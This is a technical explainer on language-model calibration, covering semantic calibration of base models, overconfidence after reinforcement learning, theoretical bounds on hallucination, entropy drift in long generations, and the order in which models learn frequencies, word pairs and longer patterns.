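At τ = 0, the slope of this expression is c − a. If the model is overconfident, c is greater than a, and a small negative τ lowers the loss. If it is underconfident, a small positive τ lowers the loss. If c equals a, no τ helps, because τ = 0 is already the curve's only minimum. The slope for a single logit during training has the same form, predicted probability minus observed frequency, but here it applies to a whole group of answers.

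Nakkiran and colleagues prove this result for complete models in their equivalence theorem. For any grouping B, a model is perfectly B-calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind, even with τ depending on the model's confidence, lowers its loss. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is nearly calibrated if and only if such adjustments could barely lower its loss.

### Predicting one's own answer

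Given the theorem, the question is whether training would find these adjustments. One difficulty is that a language model produces one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as its final answer, it has to change the probability of its first token, which may be "The".

The right change to a token's probability depends on how likely that token is to lead to the top answer. If g is the probability that a response ends in the top group, given its tokens so far and the candidate next token, the adjusted model multiplies that token's probability by 1 + (e^τ − 1)g and then rescales. Lowering the confidence from 70% to 60% requires e^τ = 0.643. If the first token is "Paris", g = 1 and the multiplier is 0.643. If responses beginning with "The" end in Paris 70% of the time, the multiplier for "The" is 0.75. For "Rome", g = 0 and the multiplier is 1.

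The network can do this calculation easily if it can already compute g, and probably can't do it otherwise. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that a base model will be semantically calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. For example, it must be able to predict from the question that it will answer "Paris" about 70% of the time, but it doesn't have to identify the correct answer.

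Only part of the reasoning behind this prediction is proved:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is B-calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its confidence lowers the loss | Proved for every grouping B |
| A base model has already made every adjustment that is easy for it to learn | Assumed |
| The adjustments are easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers | Proved only that they are then easy to represent |

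To support the assumption, Nakkiran and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu, Kalai and Nakkiran. It shows that if small networks can represent a set of corrections, then minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks leaves little to gain from those corrections. For the last step, Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could compute the adjusted token probabilities from the original ones and the values of g. Gradient descent may not find such a circuit, so the step remains partly a conjecture.

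The argument also assumes that the model has trained on text like the test questions. Nakkiran and colleagues think this is reasonable for ordinary trivia and mathematics, because the training data are so large and varied, but they don't expect it to hold for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They also claim calibration only for the model's top answer, because calibrating the probabilities of all possible answers together would require far more adjustments than a model could plausibly learn.

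### The tests

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. They used four sets of questions: GSM8K (school arithmetic), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (obscure facts chosen because GPT models often got them wrong). Each prompt began with five worked examples showing whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, with a chain of thought (written reasoning before the answer). The researchers sampled 50 responses per question at a temperature of 1, so that the samples followed the model's actual probabilities. Another language model grouped the responses when text matching wasn't enough.

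Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Models with under a billion weights were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, and calibration error had no visible relationship with accuracy. A weak model that gets most of the obscure questions wrong tends to give scattered answers, so its confidence is appropriately low. Earlier work on multiple-choice questions had found that larger base models were better calibrated, so the lack of a trend with size may be specific to semantic calibration.

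The researchers also tested their condition directly. For Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, they trained a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights) so that the adapted model would answer a GSM8K question immediately with the answer the original model would have given, right or wrong. If the adapted model could match the distribution of the original's answers, the original could presumably have predicted its own answers too. They measured the mismatch as the KL divergence between the two distributions.

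Testing five model sizes with three response styles gave 15 results. Calibration was good only when the model's answers were easy to predict. This fits the theory, but most of the pattern comes from a difference between response styles. Mismatch and calibration error were both large in the chain-of-thought cases and for the smallest model answering in sentences. The smallest model's result is the most informative, because it was answering directly and the adapter's results still marked it as an exception. A test on more question sets and model families would be more convincing.

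Using the same 50 samples to pick the top answer and to measure its share overstates that share on average. Suppose a model gives two answers with a probability of 50% each. In 50 samples, one of them will usually be ahead by chance, and the leader's average share is about 56%. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this bias, a form of the winner's curse, mostly affects questions where the top two answers are close. The paper corrects for it by picking the answer with one half of the samples and measuring its share with the other half. In each of 15 combinations of model and question set, this lowered the calibration error by 0.02 or less, which is too little to overturn the findings about base models.

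Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) partially replicated this result with newer models in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the four answer letters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The table shows the ECE of six base models and their post-trained versions, with the number of weights in brackets.

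| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The base models' calibration errors are usually small, but not zero. The same models were poorly calibrated when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked them to state their confidence as a percentage, with an ECE between 0.17 and 0.52. The theory is about how often a model gives each answer, so it doesn't predict whether these stated percentages will be calibrated.

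Base models aren't calibrated under every prompt. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) had models sort users' requests into categories, and some base models were poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.17 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.40 for Llama-3.1-8B. The confidence measure was only approximate, and the prompts contained no worked examples. Without examples, a base model may not treat the prompt as a question to answer, in which case the test is unlike the text it has learned to predict. I expect this explains part of the poor calibration.

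### What post-training changes

The equivalence theorem applies only to proper losses. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss, which is proper, so the argument still holds there. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning use other objectives, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after them, though it doesn't rule it out.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1 with a version trained by supervised fine-tuning and a version then trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference tuning. The DPO model was badly calibrated. The fine-tuned model's calibration was much closer to the base model's, even though it too had learned to follow instructions. This comparison is more useful than most because the models share a common origin, but it covers only one family. Many of the other post-trained models in the study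 were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident.

The simplest case shows why rewards might have this effect. If a model receives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward on a question is the probability it gives to the correct answer. This is the improper scoring rule from the cup-of-tea example, under which a forecaster expects a higher score from claiming certainty than from forecasting honestly. A model that maximises this reward should always give its most likely answer. Developers often limit the effect by adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite other contributing causes. One comes from work by Leng and colleagues, which found that the models used to score responses often give higher scores to confident ones, whether or not they are correct.

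In the MMLU table too, every post-trained model was more accurate than its base version but worse calibrated. Removing the chat format eliminated only a small part of the increase in expected calibration error (ECE), so the training itself is mainly responsible. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards.

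However, post-training sometimes improves calibration. In the intent classification study, it worsened calibration in five of eight models but improved it in the other three. Qwen2.5-7B's ECE, for example, fell from 0.17 to 0.07. Post-training may help when a base model doesn't reliably identify the task.

Post-training can also make a model's confidence depend more on the wording of a question. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 12 responses from Llama 2 models to each trivia question, using either a single wording or six paraphrases. They measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had less uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one. Paraphrasing raised this figure from 79.2% to 83.6% for the chat model, but only from 87.5% to 88.1% for the base model. Cox and colleagues call this calibration, but a model could be more confident in every right answer than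 in any wrong one and still be overconfident everywhere. Their results are better evidence that the base model's uncertainty is about the question's meaning, since paraphrasing improved its score so little.

The assistants people use are post-trained, and they can be poorly calibrated. Wang and colleagues tested five commercial models on three sets of difficult questions and found calibration errors between 0.17 and 0.67, even by their corrected measure. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 gave its most common answer in about 84% of samples on average, but that answer was right only 48% of the time. The base versions of these models aren't public, so we can't tell how much of the error comes from post-training.

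### Why chain of thought makes base models underconfident

When base models reason before answering, they become miscalibrated on both sets of mathematics problems. The same models are calibrated when they have to answer the same problems immediately, so mathematics itself isn't the cause. Unexpectedly, reasoning makes them underconfident rather than overconfident.

Semantic accuracy can exceed a model's confidence because it scores only the most common answer among the model's samples. Suppose that 60% of a model's chains of thought reach the right answer, and the rest contain mistakes that lead to ten different wrong answers, each reached by 4% of the chains. In 50 samples, the right answer appears about 30 times and each wrong answer about twice, so the right answer is almost always the most common. If all the questions were like this, the model's accuracy would be close to 100% and its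 confidence would be 60%. A single chain drawn at random would still be right 60% of the time, which matches the confidence.

A model in this position could greatly reduce its loss. If it could move all its probability to the answer that usually wins, it would save −ln 0.6 = 0.51 nats per question, over twenty times the saving in the 70%/60% example. But to do this it would have to favour chains that lead to 18 before it had worked out that the answer is 18. Chain of thought is useful because it allows a model to find answers it couldn't have produced immediately, and for the same reason the model can't predict its answer at the start. The LoRA adapters had the same trouble when they had to give the final answer without the reasoning. (The winner's curse can't explain the underconfidence, because it makes confidence look higher than it is.)

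Voting across chains of thought helps only if the wrong answers are scattered. If a model makes the same mistake in most of its chains, that mistake wins the vote and the model is overconfident. In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, post-trained models using chain of thought were underconfident on school arithmetic problems but overconfident on harder competition problems.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) suggests a reason for the overconfidence. It compared models with and without a reasoning chain, using the same prompt and sampling settings, in 74,944 samples from five benchmarks. With reasoning, the wrong answers agreed with each other more, so agreement between samples was weaker evidence that an answer was right. It also tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models, and none was reliably better than a plain majority vote.

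## What does calibration fail to guarantee?

A calibrated model can be wrong almost all the time. Suppose a base model has never seen the birthdays of certain people and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Its answers are right once in 365 times, as its probabilities imply, so it is perfectly calibrated. But a program that samples one answer from the model shows the user a specific date that is almost certainly wrong.

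Researchers call plausible falsehoods like this hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala (2024) argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated base model must produce them at a certain rate even if its training text contains no errors. They later generalised the argument with two colleagues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

### From generating to classifying

The general argument compares writing a statement with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then build a test in which half the items come from the training distribution, which contains only valid statements, and the other half are random members of E. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it.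 The result is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the fraction of test items it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is usually small, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ is a calibration error. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text that they make up.

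The proof starts from the fact that 2·err_iiv equals the share of real text that the model rejects plus the fraction of E that it accepts. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the fraction of E that the model accepts is at most the total probability it gives to those errors. The share of real text it rejects is at most δ more than the total probability it gives to rejected statements. That total includes the probability of rejected errors and of rejected valid statements, which have at most 1/|E| each and so at most |V|/|E| altogether. The probabilities of accepted and rejected errors sum to err, so 2·err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ.

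In the birthday example, there is one valid date and 364 errors. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as an error. It therefore misclassifies the valid date and none of the errors, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

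The bound covers every kind of error. Models seldom misspell words, because they can easily learn to tell good spelling from bad. Other errors occur because the model is poor at the task. When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, counts letters reliably. A better model can avoid such errors, but no model can work out a stranger's birthday.

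### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala distinguish arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, from systematic facts, such as sums, which follow from rules. They use the Good–Turing method to estimate how many arbitrary facts are missing from a corpus. The fraction of samples that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next sample will be new. If 200 of a corpus's 1,000 birthday mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further mentions would be of people whose birthday isn't in the corpus.

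A calibrated model must give about 20% of its probability to unseen birthdays, because real text contains them that often. Its training data doesn't show which of these dates are right, so nearly all of this probability goes to wrong ones, and we should expect errors on at least 20% of birthday facts. The model may accurately reproduce the 200 birthdays that appeared once in its training data. We count them only to estimate how often unseen birthdays occur.

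*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends this result to questions and to training text that sometimes answers "I don't know". With N training examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of examples whose question gets an answer only once in the training data, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates and an sr of 20%, the bound is about 18% minus δ. The bound can't be raised much, because a calibrated algorithm exists whose error rate is barely above sr.

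The argument doesn't explain every hallucination. Article titles usually appear many times on the web, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to invent references. They suggest that limited capacity may be one cause.

Experiments support the general pattern but not the exact numbers. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that simulations by Miao and Kearns confirm that hallucination depends on the novelty of the training set, as predicted. But Miao and Kearns report in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) that the strength of the relationship varied greatly with the model and the data, so we can't use the formula to calculate a real model's error rate.

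### Saying "I don't know"

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, so hallucinations are not inevitable, although the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* can suggest that they are. Such a model avoids the bound because it is badly calibrated. If real text always gives a date and the model always gives "I don't know", δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also describes a more useful system, which answers from a database and a calculator and otherwise abstains.

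However, poor calibration doesn't by itself prevent hallucinations. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that within Kalai and Vempala's framework, hallucination depends mainly on how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. A model that makes new statements will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. This follows from the framework's assumptions that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. These assumptions are reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can work out sums it has never seen. Das and Srivastava also point out that the framework has no separate notion of truth, since a "fact" is any statement the source of the training text can produce.

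*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) considers undecidable problems, which no program can answer correctly in every case. A system that abstains to avoid every mistake on these problems may have to leave many questions unanswered.

A transformer must always generate a continuation, but that continuation can be "I don't know". *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) therefore makes a weak objection when it argues that this requirement prevents a transformer from really abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on the obscure questions of SimpleQA. o4-mini answered nearly all of them and had an error rate of over three-quarters, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

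### Small errors add up in long texts

The calibration tests in the previous section concerned single answers, but in longer texts, errors can compound. During training, a model always continues real text, but when generating, it continues its own. If it draws an odd token, the context becomes less like the training data, which makes its next predictions worse and further odd tokens more likely.

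Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study this problem using a property that Braverman and colleagues introduced in 2020. A model Q is entropy calibrated if the entropy of its own generations equals its log loss on human text P:

H(Q) = H(P, Q)

The left side averages −log Q(x) over texts the model writes, and the right side averages it over texts people write. The model in our first example, "The cat sat on the", has an entropy of 0.83 nats and a log loss of 1.11, so it is overconfident. Models with too little entropy tend to write repetitively, and models with too much tend to write incoherently.

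Even an accurate model's entropy can drift from its log loss as it generates more tokens. Braverman and colleagues proved that if a model's KL divergence from the true distribution is ε, its entropy at step t can differ from the log loss by as much as ε + √(εt). With ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.11 at the first token and 1.01 at the hundredth.

Cao and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families, with 410 million to 72 billion weights. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens, with 5,000 examples of each kind. The models' loss per token on human text stayed roughly constant or fell slightly as the text went on. The entropy of their own text rose well above that loss, and the gap widened with length.

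Calibration error on prose barely fell as models got larger. Cao and colleagues fitted the error as proportional to model size raised to the power b, where b = 0 means that size makes no difference.

| Text | Predicted b | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

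At an exponent of −0.13, a model ten times larger has an error about 26% smaller. At −0.35, the error is about 55% smaller.

The predictions in the table come from a simple model in which text goes off track whenever the generator produces a token that appeared only once in training. If the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the probability of producing such a token falls as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training tokens. For the prose datasets, α is close to 1 and more text keeps introducing new rare words, so the probability hardly falls. Code has an α of 1.5 and fewer rare tokens, so more data lowers the probability further. The predictions are fairly close to the results, but three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

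### Correcting the drift

Lowering the temperature reduces the entropy, but Cao and colleagues found that it also raises the log loss. The generated text becomes more coherent but covers less of the variety of human writing.

In principle, a correction could avoid this drawback by applying the temperature to whole texts. It would raise the probability of every complete text to the power k, then rescale the results so that they sum to 1. At k = 1, the slope of the log loss with respect to k is H(P, Q) − H(Q). If the model's entropy H(Q) is higher than its log loss H(P, Q), this slope is negative, so a small increase in k lowers both the entropy and the log loss. But this correction is impractical because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible text.

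Cao and colleagues approximate this correction one token at a time. Their adjusted model gives token v a probability proportional to

p(v)^(1+a) × exp(−a·F(v))

where F(v) is the entropy of the text that would follow v, and a is a number fitted separately at each position. Imagine two tokens with equal probabilities, one followed by 10 nats of entropy and the other by 12. With a = 0.1, their probabilities become 0.55 and 0.45. The adjustment steers the model away from tokens that lead to trouble, while an ordinary temperature looks only at the current token.

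They prove that if we can predict F accurately enough, this procedure brings the entropy close to the log loss without raising the log loss. Let d be the average error of the predictors, and tune each a until the slope of the loss is at most e. Then the entropy and log loss of a T-token text differ by at most 2Td + Σ(1 + a_t)e. The method isn't practical, because it needs a separate predictor for every position and token. With 1,024 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is over 51 million predictors. But the theorem does show that coherence needn't reduce variety, provided that future entropy is predictable.

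Instruction tuning has a similar effect to lowering the temperature. It raised log loss and reduced entropy, leaving the largest tuned models with too little. This helps explain why assistants can write long coherent answers even though their base models drift.

### Why rewards lead to overconfidence

Log loss is lowest when the model predicts the true probabilities, but a reward for right answers is highest when the model always gives its most likely answer. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model limits the shift toward a single answer but doesn't eliminate it.

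If the penalty is β times the KL divergence from the original model p, the best distribution is

π(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the expected reward for answer y. Suppose that a calibrated model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and that a right answer earns one point. The probability of the first answer then rises to 0.65 with β = 1 and to 0.92 with β = 0.1, although it is still right only 60% of the time.

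GPT-4 is the best-known example of a model losing calibration during reinforcement learning. Two plots in OpenAI's 2023 report compare its confidence in its multiple-choice answers with how often they were right, before and after that training.

Kalai and Vempala reprint the plots to illustrate their theory, in which post-training reduces hallucinations but worsens calibration. Kalai and colleagues go further in their 2026 paper, arguing that a model trained not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated. This is true if calibration means matching the distribution of text, since a model that abstains more often than people do predicts their writing poorly. But the GPT-4 questions had only the options A to D, so abstention can't explain the poor calibration in the plots. A model that abstains can still give accurate probabilities that its answers are right.

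Developers have published little comparable evidence since. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Experiments on open models have found another source of overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six post-trained models a question and a possible answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier response or as part of the user's message. The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own response. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the token "true", 18 when the models stated a percentage, and 27 when they chose from a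 scale from "very low" to "very high".

Presenting the model's answer as if it were the user's improves calibration without retraining. It reduced the expected calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how the researchers measured confidence, but base models were still better calibrated.

### Restoring calibration

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature to the value that minimizes log loss on a set of sample questions. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, point out that the best temperature for one subject often doesn't suit another. They instead adjust the model and a set of temperature-like parameters together. One step fits the model to correct answers using cross-entropy, and another changes the parameters to increase the entropy of its predictions on other questions. They report good calibration on multiple-choice and open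 questions, especially on subjects outside the training data. Entropy isn't a proper scoring rule, since a uniform distribution has the most entropy whatever the truth is. The method therefore relies on the model being overconfident initially, and on the cross-entropy step to keep it from becoming underconfident.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use a proper scoring rule to train models to state their confidence. After answering a question, the model gives a percentage from 0 to 100. If qᵢ is its probability of stating i%, the loss is

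Σᵢ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. This is a form of the Brier loss, averaged over the percentages the model might state. It is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage closest to its true chance of being right. This loss teaches a single best guess, unlike cross-entropy, but the guess is itself a probability.

Li and colleagues further trained three post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion weights on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, and tested them on it and four other datasets. The average expected calibration error fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama, from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral and from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen. Calibration also improved on most of the other datasets, although Qwen's error on school arithmetic stayed at 0.13. This training makes the stated confidence more accurate, but a user still has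 to decide what to do with an answer that has a 30% chance of being right.

Most benchmarks give developers little reason to train models to abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular ones and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Even an answer with a 10% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. For a model with confidence c, the expected score for answering is then c − (1 − c)t/(1 − t), which is positive only if c is greater than t.

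Kalai and colleagues tested this idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried to reduce hallucinations by having each model answer twice and abstain if its answers were inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high score would not use it. When the question stated the penalty for an error, the method raised the scores of all four models. Without the method, all four scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

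These results show that different grading would favour more cautious models, but not how much current hallucination the old grading causes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes hallucination to both missing knowledge and rewards for guessing, without separating their effects experimentally.

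## What do models learn first, and why does it come first?

An untrained language model gives every token roughly the same probability. During training, it learns the statistics of text in a fairly regular order, starting with word frequencies, then pairs of neighbouring words, then longer patterns. It also learns some relations of topic and meaning surprisingly early.

### From frequencies to word pairs

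Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, followed this process in four networks trained on 852 million tokens from books and Wikipedia. Two of them, a small GPT-2 and an LSTM (an older design that reads text one token at a time), predicted the next token. The other two, BERT and a bidirectional LSTM, filled in a hidden token using the text on both sides of it. At many points in training, Chang and Bergen measured the KL divergence between each network's predictions and two reference distributions. The unigram distribution is based on how often each token appears in the corpus, and the bigram distribution on how often it appears next to the neighbouring tokens.

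The predictions of all four networks first moved toward the unigram distribution (how often each word occurs) and then away from it. They kept approaching the bigram distribution (how often each word follows the one before it) for a while longer, and then moved away from that too. Any good prediction somewhat resembles word frequencies, so the initial approach could simply reflect better predictions. The later moves away show that the networks had relied on frequencies, and then on word pairs, more heavily than a good predictor would.

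This reliance can temporarily make a model worse. "Lollipop" occurs less often than an untrained network predicts. Early in training, the LSTM's average probability for "lollipop" therefore fell, even though Chang and Bergen measured it only where "lollipop" was the right answer.

Word frequency also explained 91–94% of the variation in when the networks learned each word, compared with about 1% in children. The first words the networks learned included "and", "of" and "the", and the last included "giraffe" and "popsicle". Children's first words included "ball" and "dog".

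### Three phases in 1,418 model instances

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested whether this order depends on the model. They examined 1,418 copies of models, each saved at one point in training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion weights, and each had trained on one of two large text collections. Most were transformers, but some used Mamba or RWKV, two designs that carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention.

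For the closest comparison, the researchers trained 18 small models themselves, six of each design, and gave all three designs the same text in the same order. From step 80 onward, the log-probabilities from any two of these models had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when their designs differed.

The researchers tested the models on about 78,000 words in web sentences that none of the models had seen in training. For each word, they calculated its n-gram probability for every n from 1 to 5 and its similarity to its context. To measure similarity, they used fastText, a separate system that gives each word a fixed vector, and took the cosine of the angle between the word's vector and the average vector of the context. In a sentence about breakfast, "pancake" would usually score higher than "treaty".

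The models' predictions correlated most strongly with word frequencies at first, then with bigrams, and so on up to 5-grams. As the correlation with longer sequences rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, most of all in the largest models.

These measures overlap, since a common word often also has a high 5-gram probability. The researchers therefore fitted a regression that predicts a model's log-probability for a word from its log frequency, its log 5-gram probability and its similarity to the context. The regression weights went through three phases.

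| Phase | Weight on frequency | Weight on 5-gram probability | Weight on similarity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises sharply to its peak | Dips slightly below zero | Rises |
| 2 | Falls | Rises sharply | May dip briefly, but remains |
| 3 | Changes slowly, then settles | Changes slowly, then settles | Changes slowly, then settles |

When the weight on frequency peaked, the three quantities explained 86–98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. They explained less later in training, but still at least half. They explained less than half only at the start, during the first 32 steps in most models and up to the first 128 in the smallest.

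The 98% figure is less surprising than it sounds, because a model at that stage does little besides predict common words. Explaining half the variance later also doesn't mean explaining half of what a model can do. The fit fell most in the largest models, which began to outperform smaller ones on benchmarks in the same phase, so much of their ability probably lies in the part of their predictions that these simple statistics don't explain.

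### Meaning doesn't wait for word pairs

The correlation with semantic similarity emerged after only the first 10 to 100 training steps, while the models were still learning word frequencies. This suggests that models begin to learn meaning before they have finished learning short word sequences.

Frequency could explain part of this early correlation. Similarity scores from one of the two sets of fastText vectors correlated with log frequency at 0.67–0.69, perhaps because rare words had poorer vectors, but scores from the other set correlated at only 0.34–0.35. The regression controls for frequency, and the weight on similarity still rose in the first phase with both sets. This is good evidence that models start to favour words that fit the topic before they have learned longer sequences. It doesn't show that they calculate similarity, because a correlation can't establish how a model arrives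 at its predictions.

Larger Pythia models usually reached the phases earlier, but the smaller of the two GPT-2 sizes reached them before the larger one. The models trained on about half a million tokens per step generally reached the phases in fewer steps than Pythia, which trained on about 2 million per step. The number of tokens a model has trained on therefore doesn't by itself determine when it reaches each phase.

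### Why frequencies come first

The rule for a single training step explains why frequencies come first. Each example pushes token v's logit in proportion to y_v − p(v), where y_v is 1 if v came next and 0 if it did not. Gradient descent can change the logit by moving either the readout row w_v or the hidden state h:

Δw_v ∝ (y_v − p(v)) h

Δh ∝ Σ_v (y_v − p(v)) w_v

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

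In an untrained network, the weights are random, so the hidden states contain little that the readout can use to tell which token comes next. Over many positions, the parts of these updates that depend on the context largely cancel. The parts that remain are

average Δw_v ∝ (f(v) − p(v)) h̄

average Δh ∝ Σ_v (f(v) − p(v)) w_v

where f(v) is the frequency of token v in the corpus and h̄ is the average hidden state. Both updates raise the logits of tokens that are more common than the model predicts, and they do so in every context at once. They stop when p(v) equals f(v) for every token, which is the unigram distribution.

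Longer patterns also provide a weaker signal because each one occurs less often. Suppose that "the" makes up 5% of the tokens in a text, 25% of the tokens after "of" and 60% of the tokens after "one of". The average push on the logit for "the" from a context is the share of positions with that context, multiplied by the gap between the true and predicted probabilities of "the". The table assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a model that has already learned the simpler pattern in the row above.

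| Context | Share of positions | Predicted probability of "the" | True probability | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | 0.00002 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "of" | 3% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.006 |
| "one of" | 0.05% | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.0002 |

Many optimisers enlarge small but steady gradients, so these numbers illustrate the order and not the actual timing.

Once the model has learned how often each word occurs, its remaining errors average out across contexts. For example, it gives "the" too little probability after "of" but far too much after another "the". Raising or lowering the logit for "the" equally in every context would no longer help, so to improve further, the model has to distinguish contexts.

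### Why word pairs come next

The easiest way to distinguish contexts is by their last token, because the network already has that token's embedding at the position where it makes the prediction. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. The final hidden state is therefore the current token's embedding plus whatever the layers have added. If the layers have added nothing useful yet, the logit of token v after token x is, apart from a final rescaling,

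ℓ_v = w_v · e_x

where e_x is the embedding of x. This formula gives a score to every pair of current and next token, so it amounts to a bigram table. Whenever "the" follows "of", training moves the embedding of "of" toward the readout row of "the", and the readout row toward the embedding. The attention layers don't have to do anything.

The table is approximate. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it has 2.5 billion entries, but embeddings and readout rows of length 2,000 contain only 200 million numbers in total. Tokens that behave alike therefore have to share parts of the table.

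GPT-2's direct path from the current token to the readout gives it an architectural reason to favour bigrams. BERT doesn't have one, because it has to use attention to find the neighbours of the hidden token. Chang and Bergen argued that neither model has such a reason, because an untrained transformer doesn't treat neighbouring positions differently from distant ones, but this overlooks GPT-2's direct path.

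The direct path can't be the whole explanation, since BERT also went through a bigram phase. Chang and Bergen suggest that the order may come from the task of predicting words, and the similar phases in Mamba and RWKV somewhat support this. But both also have a direct path from the current token to the output, so they don't cleanly separate the two explanations.

### Longer patterns and induction heads

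To predict from a token further back, a network needs one part to fetch the token and another to use it. Neither part improves predictions much without the other, so both receive only weak gradients at first.

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on artificial sequences that used an alphabet of two or three symbols. Each sequence came from its own Markov chain, a random process in which the next symbol's probabilities depend only on the current symbol. Because these probabilities were chosen at random for every sequence, a model couldn't rely on one bigram table stored in its weights and had to estimate the table from the sequence it was given.

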